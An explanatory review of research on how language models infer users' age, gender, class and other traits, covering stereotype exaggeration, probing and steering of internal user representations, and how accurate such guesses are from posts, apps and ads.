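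That result is encouraging about the models' arithmetic, but the questions supplied the likelihoods, as the 2024 puzzles had. Models did worse when the numbers were embedded in a story. In a small pilot with prose scenarios, GPT-4o mini was off by 11 percentage points on average and Qwen3-8B by 30. Asking GPT-4o mini for five weighted estimates instead of one raised its error to 19 points, while a prompt that focused it on the updating step cut the error to 6. The pilot used only four scenarios per condition and two small models, so it is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

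There is more evidence on the conjunction fallacy, a simpler error that judging by resemblance can cause. Two things can't be more likely together than either is alone, so nobody is more likely to be a bank clerk and an activist than to be a bank clerk. People often judge otherwise when the description sounds like an activist.

Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, gave such a problem to Jev, a model that returns quick choices and probabilities for other software to use. Jev was right in all 500 attempts at the well-known version. In a rewritten version, which again compared an occupation with and without membership of an activist group, it was wrong in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%. Across 30 such tasks, it broke the rule in 54% of its answers. A model's perfect score on a well-known problem may therefore be a very poor guide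 to how it will judge other descriptions.

General chat models do much better at this. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports violations in 0% to 10% of English items for five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3. Jhang used newly written character sketches, which rules out memorised answers. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at its higher effort setting gave the combination a lower probability than its less likely part, as the rule requires. When the models judged the statements in separate calls instead of together, the combination's probability rose by 2 to 3 percentage points relative to that part, a small shift towards the fallacy.

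None of these studies repeats the Jason test on a current model. Someone who asks a model to profile a customer from a list of hobbies usually gives it the hard version of the problem, with a vivid description, no likelihoods and often no base rate. Running the test on GPT-6.1 Sol would be cheap and more informative than another set of textbook exercises.

### How a true difference gets exaggerated

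The error described so far is in inferring a person's group from a trait. People make a related error when they infer traits from a group, overestimating how many of its members fit their picture of it. Bordalo and colleagues, who supplied the Florida example earlier, have a theory that explains this error. In their theory, the traits that best distinguish a group (those with a high likelihood ratio) come to mind most easily, so people give them too much weight.

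Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, illustrate this with red hair. About 10% of people of Irish descent have it, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide. Red hair is a memorable sign of being Irish because it is more than five times as common in this group, even though about nine in ten people of Irish descent don't have it.

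Bordalo and colleagues call such a stereotype one with a "kernel of truth", because the difference between the groups is real and only its size is wrong. For averages, the theory gives a simple formula, in which *g* is the degree of exaggeration:

predicted mean = (1 + *g*) × own group's mean − *g* × other group's mean

Suppose one group earns $60,000 on average and another $50,000. With *g* = 0.5, the prediction for the first group is 1.5 × 60,000 − 0.5 × 50,000 = $65,000, and for the second it is 1.5 × 50,000 − 0.5 × 60,000 = $45,000. The judge ranks the groups correctly but doubles the gap between them from $10,000 to $20,000. In general, the gap is multiplied by 1 + 2*g*, so *g* = 0 means no exaggeration.

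Jeoung and colleagues tested the formula on political groups. In a long-running American election survey, Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves on scales for issues such as health insurance and defence spending. The researchers asked six language models to place each party on the same scales, and compared the results with where human respondents had placed the parties.

They also tried three remedies. In the first, they warned the model about the representativeness heuristic and explained it before the question. In the second, they asked the model for reasons. In the third, they showed the model its first answer along with the warning and asked it to revise. They scored each remedy by dividing the likelihood ratio of the model's most distinctive answer for Republicans by the share of real Republicans who chose that answer. If a model gives an answer for Republicans 50 times as often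 as for Democrats, and half of real Republicans choose it, the score is 50/0.5 = 100. The survey's own answers score 17.8.

| | *g* | Score, no remedy | Warning | Reasons | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 114.7 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 25.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 69.0 | 21.7 | 19.2 | 40.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 45.1 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 14.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 83.3 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 42.6 |
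| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 10.8 | 16.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Human respondents | 0.44 | | | | |

Every model had a higher *g* than the human respondents. If GPT-4's *g* were the same for both parties, it would make the gap between them 2.8 times its real size, compared with 1.9 times for people. *g* often varied from one issue to the next by more than its average. On a second questionnaire, about moral values, the models exaggerated less, with *g* ranging from −0.33 to 0.90, and one model didn't exaggerate at all.

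The most reliable part of the result is that the models exaggerated more than people did. Survey respondents placed themselves, while the models placed "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party", and a party's programme may really be more extreme than its average supporter. That can't explain the difference between models and people, because human respondents answered the same question about the parties.

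The remedies worked well for the four models with high scores. They did little for Qwen2.5, and two of them made Llama 3 8B worse. Both of those models started below the survey's own score, so they had nothing to correct on this measure, even though their *g* was positive. The warning is easy to add and probably worth trying, but a lower score doesn't mean the answers are accurate.

Newer models exaggerate too, according to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), which compared simulated answers with real American survey data. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real respondents' attitudes to gender roles, but between 60% and 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5% of the variation in real answers and up to 67% in simulated ones.

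These studies measured only opinions and did not test the formula on incomes or ages, so the $65,000 remains an illustration. But the theory makes a clear prediction that could be tested. If golfers earn more than bowlers, a model should overstate the difference.

### When group statistics are rational

Someone might defend these guesses on the grounds that group statistics are information, and that a guesser who refuses to use them will be wrong more often. This follows from Bayes' rule, since the base rate and the likelihood ratio are both group statistics.

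Base rates have to describe the population that the person came from. In the lawyer-engineer problem, that population is the set of 100 descriptions from which one is drawn at random. In real cases, the population is often unclear. A base rate for the whole country is wrong for the users of a dating app, and a model that isn't told the population has to assume one. The guesser also has to use whatever else is known about the individual, and should give the answer as a probability, such as a 62% chance that a customer is under 30, rather than state the customer's age group as fact.

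The defence doesn't apply to guesses based on resemblance alone, because they ignore the base rate, which the defence relies on. In the older of the two invented populations, someone who calls all 260 people with the habit young makes 170 mistakes, compared with 90 for someone who calls none of them young.

Judging by resemblance does little harm when the groups are about the same size, since the prior odds are then close to 1, or when the evidence is strong enough to outweigh any plausible base rate. Vitali and Banaji (2026) give an example of the second case in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, although they draw a different lesson from it. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Before getting more evidence, the models typically put the chance that the man was the doctor at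 about 73% and 67%. When the models learned which of the two had performed surgery, they raised or lowered this estimate sensibly.

In a second experiment, the models first solved a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant. They then read about "Person X", who was told that a man and a woman had both performed surgery. Person X said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. Both models rated Person X as unfair, unjust, inaccurate and unintelligent. Claude gave the lowest possible rating for fairness every time. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, since the models had just used gender base rates themselves.

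The charge is weaker than it sounds because, in the hospital problem, the models almost always estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery. On that assumption, the likelihood ratio is infinite and both people are certainly doctors, whatever the base rate. Person X is then wrong, so calling the statement inaccurate is consistent with the models' own estimates.

The criticism of the models is stronger for jobs other than doctor. In a pilot study, Person X said that a man seen carving a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman doing the same, and made similar claims about firefighters and construction workers. Many people who carve a pig aren't butchers, so the base rate still matters. Human participants judged Person X less harshly for these jobs than for doctors, but both models condemned the claim about butchers as strongly as the one about doctors.

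## How the guess is stored inside the model

A chatbot can estimate its user's age or class without mentioning it. Researchers look for such guesses in the numbers the model computes while reading a message.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A token's activations also depend on the text before it, so the activations at the end of a message can carry information about everything the user has written.

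Nobody gave these numbers meanings, so researchers have to find out what they encode. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a person's group from the activations:

*p* = σ(θ₁*x*₁ + θ₂*x*₂ + … + θₙ*x*ₙ), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the activations at one token and one layer, and *p* is the probability that the user belongs to the group. The researchers fit the weights θ₁ to θₙ on conversations where they already know the user's group. The function σ turns the weighted sum into a probability, and a sum of 0 gives 50%. Kosinski and colleagues used a similar weighted sum to predict age from Facebook Likes.

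Much of the later work on chatbot users builds on *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), in which Chen, Wu and colleagues studied Meta's Llama 2 Chat. The model has 5,120 activations per token at each layer. They couldn't find real chats labelled with the users' demographics, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write 13,900 conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. After each conversation, they added an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained probes on the activations at the end of that sentence.

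On conversations not used in training, the best probes were right 98% of the time for age, 97% for socioeconomic status, 96% for education and 94% for gender. Asking the chatbot worked much less well, as it refused to guess the user's gender in 88% of conversations and their socioeconomic status in 37%. In one refusal that Chen and colleagues examined, the model's middle layers favoured the correct gender, but the last two layers overrode it.

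### Steering the guess

A probe can show that information is present, but researchers have to change the activations to find out whether they affect the answer. This is called steering:

new activations = old activations + *N* × *v*

The direction *v* is a list of numbers, one for each activation, and *N* sets how far to move the activations in that direction. Chen and colleagues used a probe's weights as the direction. Probes trained on activations from the end of the user's last message, just before the model answers, gave the best results.

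The researchers wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as which car brands would suit the user. The model answered each question twice, steered towards a different value of the attribute each time, such as high or low status. GPT-4 then had to tell which answer was which. It was right on 97% of the status questions, 93% of the gender questions and all of the age and education questions. Random guessing would be right half the time.

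Steering changed the content of some answers as well as their tone. Before steering, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights when asked how to get from Los Angeles to Hawaii. When steered towards low status, it answered that there were no direct flights. Stronger steering towards high status made it recommend more expensive cars and apartments.

### Showing users the guess

Chen and colleagues put the probes into a chatbot interface called TalkTuner. A panel beside the chat showed the current estimate of the user's age, gender, education and status, with a confidence percentage for each. Users could also steer the model by fixing an attribute at a value they chose, then regenerate the answer.

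Nineteen people tried the panel while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the panel's guesses about their age, gender and education were correct 78% of the time on average. The researchers didn't ask participants about their socioeconomic status, so they couldn't check the panel's guesses about it.

Averaged over all turns, the panel was right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%). After one woman said she didn't own any dresses, the panel showed her as a man with little schooling. It switched another woman to male after she said she enjoyed outdoor activities. With only 11 women and 8 men, the difference could be due to chance, but these mistakes look a lot like stereotyping.

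A probe is meant to measure the model's guess about a user, so a reading that is wrong about the user doesn't by itself mean the probe has failed. When one man kept getting suggestions for dresses, the panel showed that the model was treating him as a woman.

Participants also used the controls to see what answers other people would get. One asked for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives, set his status to low, and got an eight-day trip. Another found that lowering education or status made the answer much shorter. A woman got better answers when she set her gender to male, and said it made her sad that the best settings didn't match who she was.

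Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the estimates, and seven worried about privacy. Participants still strongly wanted to see the panel in future, with an average rating of 6.1 out of 7. Most participants were students or researchers, so people who know less about AI might react differently.

### Stereotypes in the training chats

Another explanation for the probes' high scores is that the conversations were written to make the user's class visible. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote them under instructions that included "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's socioeconomic status", and stereotypes were an easy way to do that. Neplenbroek and colleagues point out that such data can't isolate how stereotypes affect what the model infers about the user.

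Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how well the text alone predicts these traits. He trained a simple classifier on the same conversations, using only counts of words and short strings of letters. It was right 98% of the time for age, 97% for education, 96% for status and 92% for gender, about as accurate as the probes.

When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama 2's, its accuracy fell to 90% for status and 76% for gender, so some of its clues came from GPT-3.5's writing style rather than from the user. He concludes that the probe scores can't show whether the model represents its user's attributes.

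Chen and colleagues found that probe accuracy generally rose in later layers, and took this as a sign that the probes weren't just picking up the raw text. But the later layers might simply rearrange the same clues into a form that a weighted sum can use more easily.

Their test on Reddit comments is better evidence. The gender probe reached 85% accuracy on 3,044 real users without retraining, with men and women weighted equally. They had no similar test for class.

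The criticism doesn't apply to the steering results, because they don't depend on the probe scores. However, steering with a direction learned from stereotyped conversations may make the model treat the user as a caricature of a poor person as well as someone of low status.

### Bread, beer and the mall

Neplenbroek and colleagues separated the user's identity from the stereotypes by building 14,000 conversations from templates. In each one, the user introduces themselves and then asks for advice in six more rounds, each about a food, drink, hobby or character trait. A typical line is "I am really into {}. Do you have any recommendations?", and the researchers filled the gap at random from a list.

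The lists contain 404 items linked to particular groups, more than half of them hobbies. For example, going to the mall is associated with teenagers, beer with men, and being teased as lazy with low status. The foods, drinks and hobbies come from 141 social science articles and include both stereotypes and real preferences, so a model that links one of these items to a group may have learned something true. Neutral conversations use items such as bread, water and watching movies.

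They also trained their probes differently, using only the introductions. Some introductions stated the user's group, as in "Hi, I'm a teenager", and others were just greetings, which the probes learned to label "no information". The training data mentioned no hobbies or foods, so any effect that mentioning beer or the mall had on the probes' readings had to come from the language model.

The clearest results were for race and gender. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian items, the probe indicated that Gemma 2 treated the user as Asian in 99% of cases, compared with 7% after neutral items. Stereotypically female items raised the share of "female" readings in Gemma from 36% to 93%. The increases were smaller in Llama 3.1, from 0% to 25% for Asian and from about 0% to 20% for female. In OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, both readings stayed at 0%.

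The results for age and class were more mixed. The table gives the share of probe readings for each group after neutral items, then after items associated with that group.

| Group | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 100% → 100% | 90% → 95% | 1% → 36% |
| Teenager | 0% → 42% | 0% → 20% | 0% → 1% |
| Adult | 0% → 11% | 0% → 12% | 0% → 9% |
| Older adult | 0% → 21% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 2% |
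| High status | 19% → 66% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Low status | 77% → 86% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Teenage hobbies clearly affected both Gemma and Llama, but only Gemma's class readings changed. Gemma's baseline readings are odd, though. After a neutral chat about bread and films, the probe assigned the user a class about 96% of the time and always classified them as a child. The probe was trained only on introductions, so it may misread longer conversations. The rise in high-status readings from 19% to 66% is still informative, because the neutral conversations were just as long.

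Neplenbroek and colleagues also used a measure that needs no training. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word:

surprisal = −log P(word | text so far)

The researchers gave the model the unfinished sentence about the user and checked which group's name had the lowest surprisal, meaning the model gave it the highest probability as the ending.

The surprisal measure showed class effects in OLMo that the probe had missed. Low-status items raised the share of conversations in which "low" was less surprising than "high" from 31% to 77%, and high-status items raised the share in which "high" was less surprising from 69% to 85%. Surprisal may have detected these effects because it has no "no information" option, so even a slight lean toward one word counts. In Llama, "low" was less surprising in every conversation, even those full of high-status hobbies,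 which looks more like a general bias toward the word than a judgement about the user.

### When the user has already said who they are

In another set of conversations, the user said which group they belonged to and then talked about items associated with a different one, like the man mentioned earlier who was interested in clothing design. Ideally, the model should go by the group the user stated.

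Gemma often failed this test. When a user introduced himself as white and then brought up stereotypically Asian items, the probe classified him as Asian 68% of the time and as white 32%. In Llama, the probe also got gender wrong, classifying women as male 39% of the time after they talked about stereotypically male things.

The probes' readings usually still matched the stated age, except for teenagers with childish interests. For them, the reading changed to "child" 39% of the time in Gemma, 23% in Llama and 91% in OLMo. The OLMo figure overstates the effect of those interests, since its probe already classified 65% of self-declared teenagers as children after neutral items.

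Stated income was harder to overwrite. When high-income users talked about low-status things, Gemma's probe still classified them as high status 83% of the time and as low status the rest of the time. Llama's probe classified them as high status 77% of the time and otherwise gave "no information", never low status. OLMo's probe stopped detecting low status in half of the low-income users who had high-status interests, but it never classified them as high status. In Llama and OLMo, the stereotypes seem to have weakened the stated class without replacing it.

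Users would have seen almost none of this by asking the models directly. When asked "What is my race?" or the same question about another attribute, the models hardly ever answered with the stereotyped group. If the user hadn't stated a group, they did so at most 2.4% of the time for any group or model. However, stereotypes could make Gemma less likely to repeat a group the user had stated. It correctly named the race of self-described Black users 72% of the time after neutral items and 26% after stereotypically Asian ones.

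Indirect questions revealed more. When asked questions such as which authors share the user's background, Llama mentioned Hispanic people in 34% of its answers after conversations with Hispanic stereotypes, and in none after neutral items. Questions about class, such as which phone to buy, produced almost no mentions of class. But the researchers counted only explicit mentions, so they would have missed a model that inferred someone's class and recommended a cheaper phone without mentioning class. They did notice that Llama offered "budget-friendly" options to users who had stated a low income and "high-end" ones to users who had stated a high income.

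### Restoring a stated identity, and removing a guessed one

Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the models by steering them with the probes' weights. If the user had stated a group, the researchers pushed the model's activations towards it. This worked well for class. The stated status became less surprising than the other in every conversation, for all three models. Steering also changed what the models wrote. For high-income users with low-status interests, OLMo answered the direct question correctly 54% of the time, up from 29%.

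Steering only works at the right strength. When the researchers pushed Gemma much too hard towards "male", a story about the user's hobby broke down into endless repetition about a son. Steering also worked less well for some groups. Even after steering, Llama gave another gender a higher probability for nearly half of the users who had said they were non-binary.

For users who hadn't stated a group, the researchers steered the models towards "no information", but this mostly failed to remove the stereotyped guess. After high-status items, the share of conversations in which Gemma favoured "high" fell from 60% to 50%, while in OLMo it rose from 85% to 98%. Llama's answers to indirect questions mentioned Hispanic people even more often than before, at 42%.

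This may be because the probes were trained on greetings without a self-description as their examples of "no information". The "no information" direction may therefore only represent that the user hasn't introduced themselves. If so, pushing a model towards it wouldn't remove what the model had inferred from someone's hobbies.

### Changing one detail at a time

Six rounds of stereotyped hobbies give the model many cues at once, so they don't show which detail changes the guess. An informal experiment posted online in 2026 tested single edits. Its author used 48 neutral messages on everyday topics such as travel and cooking to make 520 pairs, each with two versions that differed in one feature. The author then compared the readings for each pair in a small version of Llama 3.2, using probes modelled on those of Chen and colleagues.

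Adding a luxury term such as "five-star" changed the predicted class in 6 of 10 pairs, while a budget term such as "cheapest" changed it in only 1 of 16. The model may give more weight to luxury words, which would be sensible because people of all incomes look for bargains. But these figures count only changes of category, so the difference could also arise if neutral messages already sat close to the boundary with a higher class. A luxury word would then change the category more easily even if both kinds of word moved the estimate equally far.

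More complex grammar raised the education estimate. Typos lowered it in 8% of pairs, and removing capitals or punctuation lowered it in 7%. Switching between American and British spelling had almost no effect on any of the attributes, but these didn't include nationality, which spelling does reveal. A single emoji changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant pairs, always from male to female, and changed the predicted class in 25%.

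The author repeated the experiment on three somewhat larger models, including Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. The 31 effects compared went in the same direction in all four models, but their sizes varied. The emoji's effect on gender was less than half as strong in two of the larger models as in the original.

Readers doubted the method because the probe gave a message beginning "As a mum of three" a 50% chance of coming from a man. The author replied that the probe defaults strongly to male, giving even a neutral message a 94% chance, or log odds of about 2.75. "Dad of three" raised the log odds by about 2.75, to 5.5 (99.6%), and "mum of three" lowered them by the same amount, to 0 (50%).

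The reply explains the arithmetic, but the readers' objection still has merit. A move of 2.75 in log odds corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 16, as if one man wrote "as a mum of three" for every 16 women who did. Men hardly ever describe themselves that way. The probe also rated the writer of "My husband and I" as more likely to be male than the writer of "My wife and I", although the author doubted that this small difference would hold up with more phrases. Either the model is poor at inferring who is speaking or the probe measures that inference badly, and we can't tell which from the readings alone.

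### Information that the model doesn't use

Probes also do worse on conversations unlike the ones they were trained on. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested probes trained on planted cues, in the style of Neplenbroek and colleagues. The probes predicted three models' answers to multiple-choice questions about 13 user attributes, including income and education. They scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on messages with planted cues, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on conversations without them. Probes trained on conversations without planted cues scored about 0.7 on that type of conversation.

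Holmov and colleagues call these conversations natural, though more than half of their collection consists of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Still, a probe's perfect score on introductions is weak evidence of how it will do elsewhere. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) found that even probes trained on real users' chats beat simple baselines only in some of the later layers.

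A low score can also be misleading. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) argues that a probe's performance depends on the model, the number of examples, and how many of those examples contain any demographic evidence. An auditor with too little data could therefore get a low score and wrongly conclude that the model is unbiased.

A probe that reads the activations correctly may still find information that has no effect. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), researchers signed messages to a small Llama model with male or female names. A probe could tell the gender of the name 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, yet the names didn't change the model's answers. The model has to process the name to read the message, so traces of it in the activations aren't surprising.

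Steering is the better test of whether information matters, but it can also change attributes it isn't meant to change. Holmov and colleagues' own method changed Llama 3.1's answer about the targeted attribute 78% of the time, but it also changed the model's answers about the other attributes 37% of the time. If steering a model towards low income also makes it infer that the user is less educated, either change could explain a shorter answer.

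Researchers can also start from the model's answer and work backwards. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a user who likes the gym and lifting heavy weights. The model has to fill in the user's gender in a Wikipedia-style information box, and the researchers trace which neurons (the model's internal units) contributed to the word it chose. They call the set-up "relatively contrived", since no real user asks for such a box. But tracing a specific answer avoids the main weakness of a probe, which can detect information that the model doesn't use.

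Researchers could apply the same method to the earlier example of the rural phone user, whose occupation GPT-4 seemed to infer partly from a guess about his age. Outsiders can't inspect GPT-4's activations, but they could give the description to an open model and check whether changing its internal estimate of his age also changes the job it guesses.

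## How often the guesses are right

Probes and steering can show what a model has inferred about someone and whether the inference affects its answer. To check whether the inference is correct, researchers need people whose age or income they already know. They also need a rough idea of how much people's habits reveal about these traits, because that limits how accurate any model's guesses can be.

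### What apps, phones and brands reveal

Gender and age are easier to predict than income from the apps on a person's phone. In their study of Android users, Malmi and Weber made the two groups for each attribute equal in size, so random guessing would have been right half the time. Their classifier was right 82.3% of the time for gender, 77.1% for age (18 to 32 versus older) and 60.3% for household income (up to $40,000 versus more).

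The individual apps help explain the difference. When two groups are the same size, an app's likelihood ratio is the share of its users in one group divided by the share in the other. Women made up 97% of Period Tracker's users, a ratio of 97/3 ≈ 32, so using the app is almost enough to identify someone as a woman. Fitbit had the largest weight for higher income, but only 75% of its users were in the higher-income group, a ratio of 3. None of the sixteen apps that Malmi and Weber list as most predictive of income reached 80%.

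Some possessions are better evidence of income than others. *Coming apart?* (Bertrand and Kamenica, 2020) used yearly surveys of American shoppers to test how well thousands of products and brands distinguish the rich from the poor. In 2016, knowing whether someone owned an iPhone correctly identified their income group 69.8% of the time. No other brand did as well in any year since 1992.

That figure is easy to misread, especially in summaries such as Chicago Booth's, which calls the iPhone "69 percent predictive" based on an earlier version of the paper. It doesn't mean that 69% of iPhone owners were rich. Bertrand and Kamenica compared equal numbers of people from the top and bottom quarters of household income and left out everyone in between. Guessing "rich" for owners and "poor" for everyone else is then right this often:

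accuracy = ½ + ½ × (ownership among the rich − ownership among the poor)

An accuracy of 69.8% therefore means that ownership differed by about 40 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters. Suppose, using invented figures that fit this result, that 70% of the top quarter, 50% of the middle half and 30% of the bottom quarter owned an iPhone. Half of all people would then own one, and the top quarter would make up 0.25 × 0.70 / 0.50 = 35% of the owners. Guessing that every iPhone owner was in the top quarter would be wrong about two times in three.

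The same data give only weak support to the rule that a cheaper phone means a lower income. Not owning an Android phone predicted high income with 58.9% accuracy, so Android ownership differed by only about 18 percentage points between rich and poor people.

Such cues also go out of date. In 1992, use of Grey Poupon mustard correctly predicted a person's income group 61.5% of the time, but by 2004 it was no longer among the ten most predictive brands. Hip-hop artists kept mentioning it as a status symbol, including in 15 songs in 2011, so a model trained on the lyrics could still link it to wealth.

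Many weak cues together can still be strong evidence. Using all the products and brands in the survey, Bertrand and Kamenica's program identified a person's income group 85% to 89% of the time. But it had more than 7,000 answers about each person and only had to distinguish the top quarter of incomes from the bottom quarter. Someone who asks a chatbot to profile a customer might supply only five facts, and the customer could have any income.

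Rich people also shop in cheap places. *High Socioeconomic Status is Associated with Diverse Consumption* (He and Tsvetkova, 2025) used phone location data to link neighbourhoods in New York State to the shops their residents visited. Residents of richer neighbourhoods spread their visits over more brands (a correlation of 0.29 with income) and more price levels (0.36). The cheap supermarket Lidl drew visitors from relatively well-off areas, while the luxury brand Gucci drew them from relatively poor ones.

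He and Tsvetkova suggest that people with money are freer to shop according to taste. If so, a visit to a cheap shop is weaker evidence of a low income than it seems, because rich people go there too. Their data are by neighbourhood, though, so Gucci's visitors could be the richest people in poorer areas, and people can visit a shop without buying anything.

Brands were still informative when combined. A formula based on visits to 924 brands predicted neighbourhood income with a correlation of 0.75. Predicting a neighbourhood's income is easier than predicting one person's, because individual differences tend to average out.

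### How to score a guess

Accuracy is the share of guesses that are right, and it can make a useless method look good. Of the 633 participants in *When Ads Become Profiles* who were in the labour force and gave their employment status, 359 worked full time, 199 worked part time and 75 were unemployed. Someone who always guessed "full time", without looking at any evidence, would be right 56.7% of the time. The score from always guessing the most common group is called the majority baseline. Guesses from people's real chat histories mostly do no better than this baseline.

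The F1 score exposes the trick. It combines precision, the share of people placed in a group who belong there, with recall, the share of the group's members whom the method finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Always guessing "full time" has a precision of 0.567 and a recall of 1 for full-time workers, so its F1 for that group is 0.72. Its F1 is 0 for part-time and unemployed people, because it never guesses either. The average over the three groups, called macro F1, is 0.24. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had an accuracy of 62.0%, only 5 points above this baseline, but its macro F1 was 0.35, so it identified some of the part-time and unemployed people.

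For age and income, the size of the error also matters. Researchers number the brackets in order and average the distance between the guessed bracket and the true one. A guess of 25 to 34 for someone aged 45 to 54 is two brackets off. On this measure, the best guess without evidence is always the middle bracket, since the most common one may be near the end of the range.

### Posts

In the best-known study, Staab and colleagues tested nine models in 2023 on the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer about 95% of the time.

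The overall figure says little about income or occupation, because it depends on how many labels each attribute had.

| Attribute | Labels |
|---|---|
| Sex | 311 |
| Location | 251 |
| Relationship status | 168 |
| Age | 149 |
| Education | 123 |
| Occupation | 79 |
| Income | 53 |
| Place of birth | 50 |

Sex and location account for nearly half of the 1,184 labels, and income for less than 5%. A model could get every income wrong and still score above 95% overall if it got everything else right.

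Staab and colleagues labeled the profiles by reading them and inferring the attributes themselves, sometimes with a search engine, so the labels aren't the users' own answers. They could also see which forums the comments came from, and the models couldn't. The 85% therefore measures how often a model agreed with careful human readers about users whose comments gave those readers enough clues to infer an attribute. The readers rated nearly three-quarters of the labels at the two easiest of five difficulty levels. The test doesn't measure accuracy for the many users who never gave away their income.

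Staab and colleagues kept the Reddit data private to protect the users, so later researchers have often used synthetic data. *SPARC* (2026) describes SynthPAI, a public collection of more than 7,800 comments written by language models playing invented people. Its creators checked their conclusions against real data, but the invented comments may contain the same kind of stereotypes as the synthetic chats used to train probes.

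Two studies with synthetic people show how much the baseline matters. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) predicted the ages of SynthPAI's 300 authors from a model's internal state after it had read their comments. The predictions were off by 6.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. Of eight other attributes, the paper reports that predictions of sex, relationship status and education beat always guessing the most common value.

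*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) used invented profiles with pictures and text. The best model, a version of Gemini, averaged 54% accuracy across twelve attributes, compared with 36% for human participants. Attributes that people found easier were generally easier for the models too. The 54% average is well below the 85% on Reddit, but the attributes and data were different, so the drop doesn't mean that models have got worse.

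All these scores also depend on whether a model may decline to answer. The test prompt in *GraphProfiler* (2026) tells the model to answer "Unknown" if the texts don't support an inference, and not to guess from stereotypes. A model that answers only the easy cases will be right more often, so accuracy on such a test means little without the share of people the model gave an answer for.

### Advertisements

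*When Ads Become Profiles* is a better test of income guesses because its participants reported their own income. Australian volunteers installed a browser plugin that recorded the ads they saw on Facebook and filled in a questionnaire. After filtering, the researchers had 435,314 ad views from 891 people. Gemini described each ad, wrote a short profile for each browsing session, and combined each person's session profiles into a final guess.

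The paper compares Gemini with a baseline that always guesses the most common group in Australia, according to the census or, for politics, an election study. But the volunteers were unlike the wider population. Most were men, most had degrees, and only 3% preferred the Liberal–National Coalition, the baseline's guess for politics. Always guessing the most common group among the volunteers gives a second baseline.

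| Attribute | Groups | Most common in Australia | Most common among volunteers | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 36.5% | 63.5% | 74.9% |
| Age | 7 | 20.8% | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Education | 3 | 21.8% | 42.0% | 44.9% |
| Employment | 3 | 56.7% | 56.7% | 62.0% |
| Party preference | 5 | 3.1% | 37.1% | 39.9% |
| Income | 12 | 9.3% | about 16% | 9.1% |

The national baseline is reasonable for an outsider who knows nothing about the volunteers, and Gemini looks impressive against it on everything except income. The second baseline is a better test of whether the ads help tell one volunteer from another, and against it only the results for age and gender are strong. Gemini's lead on education shrinks from 23 points to 3. Its macro F1 for education is still 0.34, well above the 0.20 from always guessing "bachelor's degree", so the ads did carry some information about schooling.

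For age, even the wrong guesses were usually close. Gemini missed by 0.85 brackets on average, roughly half the error of always guessing 45 to 54, which would have missed by about 1.6. The paper's baseline is weaker. It always guesses 25 to 34, the most common bracket, and misses by 2.04.

For income, the model missed by 2.73 brackets on average. The paper calls this "substantially better" than random draws from the census, which missed by 4.06. But always guessing the most common national bracket missed by 3.07, and always guessing the volunteers' middle bracket would have missed by about as much. The ads therefore gave some information about income, reducing the error by about a tenth, but far too little to support the paper's claim that wrong guesses still put people in accurate categories such as "low-income".

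Facebook chooses ads partly from what it has inferred about a user, so Gemini may have been recovering the platform's guesses as well as making its own. The poor result on income is therefore more striking, because the evidence came from a system built to sort customers.

The researchers also asked six people to guess from the ads in 100 browsing sessions, and gave the same sessions to newer models. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses.

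| Attribute | Six people, on average | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74 | 60 | 76 | 75 |
| Age | 22 | 36 | 31 | 30 |
| Education | 34 | 46 | 46 | 51 |
| Employment | 38 | 49 | 51 | 53 |
| Income | 8.5 | 14 | 11 | 8 |

The six people did about as well as the best models on gender and worse on age, education and employment. They looked at the images, while the models worked from text descriptions of the ads, so the comparison isn't quite even. Their scores on education and employment were also easy to beat. The sessions mirrored the make-up of the whole group, so always guessing "bachelor's degree" or "full time" would have been right roughly 40% of the time, more often than the six people were.

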